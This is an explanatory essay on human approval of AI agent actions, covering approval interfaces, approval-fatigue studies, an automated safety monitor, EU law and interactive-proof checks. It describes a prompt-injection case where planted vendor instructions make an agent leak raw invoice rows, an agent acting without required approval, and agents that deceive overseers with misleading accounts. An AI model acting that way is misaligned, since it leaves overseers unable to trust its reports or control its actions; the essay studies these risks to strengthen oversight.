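# Should Human Overseers Be Able to Question an AI Agent Before Approving Its Action?

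## What does an overseer see when an agent asks for approval, and what would questioning add?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Many agents pause to ask a person for permission before taking a consequential action. This person, the overseer, usually sees a fixed approval request. The software determines the request's content in advance, and the overseer can accept or refuse it but cannot ask questions. The alternative is questioning, in which the overseer asks the agent questions and reads its answers before deciding. Questions might reveal a risk that the request omits, but they also let the agent argue for its proposal and take up the overseer's time.

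Products involve a person because software often cannot work out what the user would accept. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of an instruction to delete all temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which no list of forbidden commands captures. Of the 21 agent products they surveyed as of April 2026, 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

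### From proposal to decision

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, which names a function and fills in arguments such as the recipient, subject and attachment. Ordinary software then reads the call and runs the function, so a developer can add a check before the function runs.

LangChain's agent framework checks every tool call against the developer's policy. If the policy requires a person's decision, the software saves the run's state and pauses. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes one way to resume. The software records the function and its arguments before the pause. If the overseer approves, the software restarts the agent's program, loads the results of finished steps from its log, runs the approved call and continues. If the overseer refuses, the call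 does not run. LangChain's software then returns the refusal to the agent with any feedback, and the agent can try another approach. If nobody answers within a time limit, the developer's code can reject the request or pass it to a manager.

Some of these pauses can last for months, which leaves time for the overseer to ask questions. Cloudflare's sample screen shows an amount, a short description and the requester's name above buttons to approve or reject, but it has no place to ask a question.

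### The invoice example

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which such a screen hides the problem. An agent has the job of reconciling supplier invoices for a user, who tells it to share "summary totals only" with an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions (prompt injection). It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. Later, it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

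Each part of the request looks acceptable. The user has permitted the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name reveals no problem. The problem is how the agent made the file and a restriction the user stated at the start, neither of which appears on the screen. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the call itself, such as a message to a prohibited address. An overseer who approves sending report.csv makes an unsafe approval, which means allowing an action they should have refused.

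How much of this an overseer can find out depends on the design of the request.

| Design | What the overseer gets in the invoice example | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Bare description | A line such as "Send the report to the auditor?" | ChatGPT Actions and Manus, in the survey by Wang and colleagues |
| Exact command | The tool, the auditor's address and the name report.csv | Claude Code's default, in the same survey |
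| Request with evidence | The user's restriction and a record of the raw rows going into the file | A prototype by Hossain and colleagues |
| Approval with comments | The request plus a text field that goes off with the decision | Claude Code, for some requests |
| Dialogue | Answers to the overseer's own questions before the decision | No category in the survey |

The prototype in the third row, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's restriction, lists the exact pending transfer and summarizes the relevant history in one sentence, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The overseer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. They come from an action log, which the surrounding software keeps without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

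The log traces each file back to its sources by a deliberately cautious rule. If the agent writes a new file *z′* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the recorded ancestry *L* of the new file includes at least the ancestry of every input:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

Sensitive origins therefore never drop out of the record unnoticed. But a permitted table of totals also comes from raw invoice rows, so origin alone cannot distinguish it from a forbidden file. The software also has to determine whether the agent copied the rows or added them up. An overseer who sees only the origin may make the opposite error and refuse a file that the auditor should have had.

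The prototype also ties each approval to the arguments the overseer reviewed, and checks again if they change. Questioning would need the same safeguard. If a question leads the agent to swap the attachment, the overseer has to see a new request, because the old one no longer describes what the agent will do.

### What existing products let an overseer do

Wang and colleagues sorted approval mechanisms by what they show the overseer and how they let the overseer respond. Some products show only a bare "allow this action?" prompt. Others show the literal command, which technical users can judge but others mostly cannot. Among the richer displays, some explain why an action counts as risky, while others show the changes to a file line by line, lay out a plan of the coming steps, or give a summary that the overseer can expand. The richest displays mostly accompany file edits and whole plans,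 while everyday requests to run a single command tend to come with one line of text.

The responses an overseer can give vary less. Besides yes and no, the most common option is to remember the choice, so that the software stops asking about that kind of action. LangChain's framework also lets the overseer edit the arguments before the call runs. Devin, another programming agent, and Microsoft's Agent Framework accept comments on a plan or at a checkpoint. Neither of the two classifications includes asking the agent something and reading the reply before deciding. Comments come closest, but in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the overseer sends the comment together with the approval or refusal. That works well for an instruction sent with a refusal, such as "Totals only, please," but if the overseer sends "What is in this file?" with an approval, the reply comes too late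 to inform the decision.

Users can still refuse the request, type a question into the chat and wait for the agent to propose the action again. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical users, similarly advises readers who don't understand what the agent is trying to do to stop it and have it explain what it is doing and why. That is sensible advice for a cryptic command, but it helps less with report.csv, because the overseer understands the request and so has no cue to stop.

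Some actions never reach the overseer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no chance to approve or refuse what it did there. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They could question Claude only after it had acted, and they learned from the browser's console, not from its answer, that the software had marked the call as needing no approval.

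### What questions could bring out

In the invoice example, any of several plain questions would reveal the problem if the agent answered accurately. The overseer could ask "What does each row of report.csv contain?" or "Which files did you use to make it, and what did you take from each?" The overseer could also ask the agent to compare the attachment with the user's original instruction. "Is this safe to send?" is a weaker question because an agent that mistook the planted note for a legitimate instruction has no reason to answer no. The overseer could also open the file instead of asking the agent.

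Whether the agent can answer accurately depends on why the risk is hidden. The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as taking "summary totals" to mean a spreadsheet with totals at the bottom and leaving the invoice rows above them. Its working material then contains everything needed for a correct answer, and a question about the spreadsheet's contents has a good chance of revealing the mistake.

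The risk may instead depend on a fact the agent does not know. For example, the auditor's firm may have lost the contract that morning, or the auditor's address may forward mail to outsiders. Questioning the agent cannot reveal such a fact. A confident guess would do harm, and the most useful reply would be that the agent has not checked, so that the overseer at least knows where to look.

An agent may also deliberately conceal what it is doing by giving a misleading account of its action. It might do this to pursue its own aim, or because the planted note also told it to describe report.csv as a table of totals. Questioning such an agent produces more statements from the source that is misleading the overseer. Designers of permission systems have mostly not addressed this danger. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and found that all but one assume a benign agent and a benign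 provider. Designers usually worry instead about an agent that is tricked by planted instructions or makes things up.

Agents also ask people questions, and the documentation tends to treat this under the same heading as approval. LangChain has a response type for tools that let the agent ask the user something. Cloudflare describes "MCP elicitation", in which an outside service connected to the agent asks the user for missing details. Clarifying questions can help a great deal when instructions are vague. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which such questions raised success on programming tasks by up to 74 per cent. But the agent chooses what to ask about, so the overseer's own questions matter most on points where the agent sees no difficulty. An agent that has accepted the vendor's note as part of its job, for example, has nothing to clarify and will not bring up the raw rows.

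### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but largely does not specify how to provide it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it.

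The article doesn't give overseers a right to question the system. One can argue that they sometimes need to ask a question to interpret an output correctly, and that the article's reference to available interpretation tools is broad enough to include dialogue. But a good log or a well-designed fixed approval request could meet the same duty. A bare yes-or-no prompt is harder to defend when it omits information the overseer needs to interpret the action. The article does require at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

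DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's version of the draft European standard on human oversight, similarly has headings on overriding and reversing outputs, testing for over-reliance and support for interpreting outputs, but none on questioning. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts its application on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

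The invoice agent probably would not count as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, and reconciling invoices does not clearly fit any of them. A general-purpose agent could still fall under the rules. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as covering such products when their documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Adding a human approver does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

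### Three answers to the design problem

The law leaves the choice open, and one position is that overseers should be able to question the agent. A fixed request contains only what its designer thought to include, whereas an overseer can ask about anything that looks odd. The agent also has the details of the task ready. For this to work, overseers must know what to ask and agents must answer truthfully. Researchers have tested related arrangements in debate and consultancy experiments, in which a less informed judge hears from one or two experts.

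Hossain and colleagues would instead improve the fixed evidence, so that the overseer does not have to think of the right question or trust the reply. Their approach depends on how complete the record is. In one test, the software that finds violations caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with a complete record and 51 of 80 when parts of the record were missing. In their user study, people who had the ledger still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

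The remaining position is that overseers should take their questions to the action log, a colleague, or a second AI model that did not propose the action. An independent source is not defending its own proposal, but it may lack the agent's knowledge of the task. Wang and colleagues stress that an attacker who can plant instructions for the agent may also be able to plant them for a second model that checks it.

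## How well do people judge requests they cannot question?

Whether questioning is worth adding depends partly on how well overseers judge requests without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment from August 2026 in which only 143 of 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6 per cent) refused a clearly dangerous command. The company had hired them through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study's software replaced the text of one permission request with the dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

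Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of a person. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both.

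The testers also did worse as they handled more requests. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue. Auto mode's catch rate stayed about the same.

### Limits of the tester study

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Someone guarding a year of their own work may well read more carefully. But people also tend to take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, which would have the opposite effect on the result. Each tester also met just one dangerous command. The study therefore measures how often an unsuspecting person notices a single, obvious danger. It leaves out how people behave after a near miss and how they handle a request like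 the one for report.csv, where the danger lies in earlier steps.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The catch rate is hard to interpret without that figure, because a tester who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The company also does not report how the software chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent reflects which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

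Auto mode's 89 per cent also depends on the test commands. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still misses 11 per cent of the harmful actions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had found that it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate. Anthropic had also called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The company had a commercial interest in the August result, which it published to support changing the default. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise.

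No group of testers could question the agent, so the experiment provides a baseline but does not show whether questioning improves their decisions. Most testers approved the command even though it was on the screen. Being able to ask "What will this delete?" might have helped them catch the danger.

### Refusals in everyday use

Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

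Overseers can judge well and still refuse few requests. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect overseer approves 97. The 39 per cent refusal rate for plans suggests that the same people do object when requests are rarer and easier to understand. But users also reject plans they consider safe because they prefer a different approach. The gap between 3 and 39 per cent therefore reflects both closer attention and a wider range of reasons for refusing.

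Many users have set up Claude Code to show them fewer requests. About half of command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. Users in those sessions would not benefit from being able to question requests, because no requests appear.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

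### What happens when the request contains more evidence

Anthropic's testers overlooked a danger they could see, while Hossain and colleagues studied how people judge requests when the danger may not be on the screen. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four interfaces, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

The simplest interface showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The log interface also included the user's original instruction and a full chronological record of events. The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log interface but organized them around the consequence of the proposed action.

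| Measure | Short description | Exact arguments | Instruction and log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

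Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the log, and by another 8.3 points when the ledger organized the same material. Decisions with the ledger took about twice as long as with the short description, and volunteers found the work considerably more demanding. The share of legitimate requests they wrongly refused also rose, from 8.3 to 14.2 per cent.

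The benefit of organizing the evidence is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true difference under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that the ledger sped up decisions, by about five seconds each, is somewhat stronger. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

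The study mostly measures how well people judge requests when they are paying attention, because the volunteers knew that judging requests was their job and half the requests were unsafe. It gives a rough idea of what questioning could achieve for attentive overseers, since one who asked the right questions and got accurate answers could learn much of what the log contains.

People sometimes approve actions that go beyond the assigned task even when the request is clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds on a simulated day of errands and travel. In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the agent's 18 actions. The requests named the data, recipient or amount in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and the group approved these 40.3 per cent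 of the time, compared with 94.1 per cent for the necessary actions.

Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they had not asked for it. Twelve let it read private messages that the task did not require, which is harder to justify.

### Checking what an agent has already done

More information about an agent's work can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. The system displays a trace, a running record of the agent's plan, steps and screenshots. The participants mostly judged finished answers, so the studies are only indirect evidence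 about how people approve proposed actions.

In the initial study, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a text that linked to its evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough, and the participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer, which is a form of overreliance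 on AI, often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The overall approach made sense to them, and they missed the agent's error in carrying it out.

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and compared this version with the original display. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the original. But participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, only two more than with the original. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. All these estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the confidence interval for the time saving includes zero.

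The weaker result may be partly due to the source of the evidence. The ledger study by Hossain and colleagues drew on an independent action log, while the new Magentic-UI display followed the agent's own account. The display made that account easier to read but could not correct its errors. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the checklist showed a green tick.

Three participants in the last study asked for a chat in which they could question the agent about its justifications. This is some evidence that people want such a chat, but it doesn't show that having one would have improved the participants' judgments.

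### Why people stop reading

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers studied a similar problem called habituation, in which people respond less to something they encounter repeatedly. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) report that earlier researchers inferred "warning fatigue" from finding that people were least likely to obey the most common browser warning. Later researchers measured attention directly with eye tracking, mouse movements and brain scans, and found that it fell after two or three exposures. In an experiment described in the review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures.

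Some loss of attention to a repeated warning is harmless, because nobody needs to read the same sentence twice. But Kirwan and colleagues found that the loss continues with further repetition. They scanned the brains of 22 people who viewed 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots six times each, and activity in regions involved in vision and attention kept falling. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings, but that response faded about as much as the response to ordinary screenshots. Participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so the study measured fading attention but did not test whether it leads to bad decisions.

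Approval requests also look alike even when their contents differ. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can habituate even to a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar ones. The same could happen with a dangerous command that appears in the same box as fifty routine ones.

*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that attention lost to habituation recovers after a period without warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance can counter the decline. Habituation may also depend on what is at stake. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a habituation experiment that was repeated with an added payment and some smaller changes. The repeat did not reproduce the original data.

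Approval fatigue can also be partly reasonable. An overseer who has seen a hundred harmless requests in a row has some reason to trust the agent, and may sensibly spend less time on the next one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners monitored agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were.

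The field study *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approval rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved. But comments per review also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79. Reviewers can use comments to ask about the code, so being able to ask questions does not by itself keep people engaged.

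Reducing the number of requests may not be enough to improve people's judgement. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for when the agent should act, ask or stop. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8 per cent of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that judged every action. The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which requests they saw.

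### Missing information and inattention

People can recognize obvious dangers when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players knew to expect attacks, which made up about a third of the commands. They missed 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive ones, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 per cent of their dangerous commands. This is not a controlled comparison, because the data come from a game on a personal blog and the commands differed, but the gap is too large for a lack of knowledge alone to explain.

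The players' alertness had a cost. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45 per cent of the time.

Players also did much worse when the danger was not in the command itself. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in another file. A log just above the request showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but players approved the command 64.7 per cent of the time. Asking what the script does could have alerted them to this, but only if something had prompted them to ask.

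Reports of real damage suggest that skipped reviews are a more common problem than uninformative requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information for an informed decision, so at least six reports involved both problems. People do not publish every incident, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

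A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters for questioning. Let *a* be the share of unsafe requests that an overseer actually considers, and suppose that the overseer approves all the others by reflex. Let *m* be the share of considered unsafe requests that the overseer still approves. Then:

unsafe approval rate = (1 − *a*) + *a* × *m*

Answers to questions can reduce *m*, but they don't help with requests the overseer never considers. Suppose Anthropic's testers spotted danger in the requests they considered as often as the game's players did in obviously destructive commands. Then *m* is 0.117, and the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent implies that *a* is about 0.15. Even perfect answers would have raised their catch rate only to about 15 per cent. The ledger's advantage over a short description would also shrink, from 31 percentage points among attentive volunteers to about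 5 among people who considered 15 per cent of requests. These figures combine results from different people and tasks, so they are only illustrative.

Inattention probably accounts for most unsafe approvals in long, routine sessions. Missing information matters more when people examine each request. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers with the short description made 66 unsafe approvals and those with the ledger made 29, which suggests that better evidence could prevent roughly half of such errors.

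Questioning an agent might also make overseers more attentive, but merely having the option seems unlikely to. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks through a chat window with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupted people's work and were easy to verify. Similarly, the option to question a request can help only if the overseer has a reason to stop at that request.

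## Which questions can expose a risk that the request leaves out?

An overseer who stops to examine a request needs to ask a question that a merely plausible answer won't satisfy. The best theoretical reason to think such questions exist comes from computer science, where researchers have studied since the 1980s how a weak party can test a much stronger party's claims without trusting it.

### Testing a claim without trusting its source

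*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier may be unable to work out the answer alone. It needs checks that catch a false statement with a known probability, however the prover replies.

Multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, gives a simple example. Suppose a prover claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. Redoing the whole multiplication would take a lot of arithmetic. In a much quicker method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*. If *C* is correct, the two always match. If *C* has a wrong entry in its third column, say, then with the other numbers in *t* fixed, they can match for at most one of the two possible values of the third number.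 A wrong *C* therefore fails at least half the time, and it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks with fresh random columns. The prover has to commit to *C* before seeing *t*, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes two ways such a test can fail. In a soundness error, the test accepts a false claim, even one defended by a prover that picks its answers to deceive. In a completeness error, it rejects an honest proof of a true claim. For an overseer, these correspond to approving an unsafe action and refusing one that should have gone ahead. When software does the checking, both errors can be very rare. All six protocol families in the paper have a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million.

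### A model in which the person makes mistakes

The classical theory of interactive proofs does not account for people misreading things or getting tired. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make the verifier a fallible human. In their main example, an AI model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer has to decide whether to accept it.

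Before the dialogue starts, the organizer writes a complete list of what the claim requires, for example, that no speaker is scheduled for two sessions at once. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose the organizer draws the requirement for Lee, who gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15. The check fails whatever the AI answers, because the recorded times overlap.

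The organizer rejects after a single failure. Each pass adds evidence, and the organizer accepts once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If the rounds run out first, the organizer also rejects.

How much a pass is worth depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every bungled check passes, so the chance that a false claim gets through one round is at most:

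*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The organizer accepts when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the largest acceptable chance of approving a false claim. If *δ* is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. With Freivalds's check and a person who makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence, so it reaches 32 on the fifth pass and the organizer accepts.

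Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for each kind of error. The organizer accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, even if the AI is dishonest and adapts its answers as the conversation goes on. The guarantee for true claims requires an honest AI, because the AI has to supply usable answers. If it does so with probability at least *a* in each round, and *K* rounds are enough to reach the threshold, the organizer accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)ᴷ. When *a* and *c* are both 99 per cent and *K* is five, this minimum is about 90 per cent.

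Human mistakes therefore make each pass weaker evidence against a false claim, and they also make a true claim more likely to fail.

Clarifying questions add no evidence in this model, because a false claim has no known chance of failing them. Asking "Can you explain this entry?" may lead the organizer to something suspicious, but an AI could also explain a conflicting schedule fluently. Each clarifying question still uses up a round.

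The guarantee can require an impractical number of checks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a ten-session conference with 100 requirements and an organizer who performs each check correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. Random checks would have to produce 332 passes in a row to reach the 5 per cent target. Someone willing to do only 20 rounds could never accept a schedule, even a good one. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

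Several small checks can still be more reliable than one large one. In a matrix example, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices correctly 93.8 per cent of the time. That person could miss a wrong product up to 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent when using five of Freivalds's checks. But this result depends on how mentally demanding they assume the full multiplication to be. When they halve that load, the full multiplication also meets both of their error targets.

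Neither example needs a conversation. The organizer could look up Lee's sessions without the AI's help, and anyone can run Freivalds's check on a finished answer. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis does not settle whether dialogue is better than displaying the same evidence. The theory strongly supports checking particular facts against reliable records. The more modest case for asking the agent is that it may be able to find the right record quickly in a long log.

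### How many checks would an agent's plan need?

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how well random questioning could work for an approval request. Suppose an agent proposes a plan that violates 10 per cent of its requirements. The overseer picks requirements at random, asks the agent to show that the plan meets each one, and checks the answers against the action log. Each pick has a 90 per cent chance of being a requirement the plan meets, so the probability that 29 independent picks miss every violation is 0.9²⁹, or about 5 per cent.

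Suppose the overseer fails a sound item 2 per cent of the time and refuses any plan with a failed item. A sound plan would then pass all 29 checks with probability 0.98²⁹, or about 56 per cent, so the overseer would refuse nearly half of all sound plans.

Rare violations are much harder to find. If the plan breaks one requirement out of 50, the overseer needs 149 draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. With that many draws, a sound plan would pass only about 5 per cent of the time.

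| Situation | Checks needed | Chance that a sound plan survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of requirements violated | 29 | 56% |
| The same, but the overseer recognizes only half the violations drawn | 59 | 30% |
| 1 of 50 requirements violated | 149 | 5% |
| The same, but the overseer never draws an item twice | 48 | 38% |
| The overseer checks all 50 requirements once | 50 | 36% |

These figures assume that the overseer has a complete list of requirements, the log is accurate, and mistakes are independent. Except in the second row, they also assume that the overseer recognizes every violation in the sample. The error rate stays at 2 per cent, although a real person would probably make more mistakes by the hundredth check.

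The overseer can reduce wrongful refusals fairly easily by looking again at any item that seems to fail. If errors on the first and second looks are independent, the chance of wrongly failing a sound item falls from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, and a sound plan passes all 29 checks about 99 per cent of the time. The second look helps less if the overseer misreads the same confusing log entry both times.

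An incomplete list is a more serious problem. In the invoice example, if the overseer's list covers the recipient, the tool and the file format but leaves out the user's "summary totals only" restriction, no number of random draws will expose the raw invoice rows.

### How reliably do people judge single steps?

An experiment by the research group Ought (2020) suggests that a 2 per cent error rate is far too optimistic for some kinds of check. It tested factored evaluation, in which different people each judge one small part of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge then saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. As in the model by Zhang and colleagues, one weak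 step was enough for the whole claim to be rejected.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Under the settings that worked best in hindsight, the judges' combined verdicts rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones. Under another reasonable setting, the combined verdicts accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

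In eight of the nine false claims that the judges accepted, they overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting points all looked relevant and showed that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but none showed that this was because of its political statement. The reviewer valued the film's artistic treatment of history.

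The request to send report.csv has a similar gap, because nothing on the screen shows that the file contains only totals. Ought's judges also had to interpret prose, which is harder than comparing two times or two file names. An overseer can probably tell reliably whether the agent read a certain file, but much less reliably whether a document counts as a "summary".

Zhang and colleagues tested their protocol in simulations, not on people. One AI model defended an answer and another questioned it, without the random checks or the evidence threshold. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told to defend wrong ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the verifier, accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, but that difference could be due to chance.

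On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier did no better than guessing. It accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a revision and only 25 per cent of the correct ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which reports on the same method, attributes this failure to a lack of knowledge, because a verifier that doesn't know the field can neither confirm a good answer nor spot a flawed one. An overseer who approves database commands without knowing what they do presumably has the same problem.

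### Following up a suspicion

Random checks make no use of what the overseer already finds odd. If a plan violates one of 50 requirements, a question about a randomly chosen requirement has a 2 per cent chance of finding the violation. An overseer whose hunch leads to the right requirement one time in five does as well with one question as with 11 random ones.

A targeted question can also expose an incomplete answer. Suppose the overseer asks what went into report.csv and the agent mentions only a table of totals, but the log lists the invoice file as a source. An overseer who compares the reply with the log can see the omission and has a reason to doubt the rest of the agent's account.

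If the agent says instead that it used the rows only to calculate totals, the overseer cannot confirm this from a log of the file's origins and would have to open report.csv. A targeted question is therefore only as useful as the records available to check the answer, and it may save no work when the file is short.

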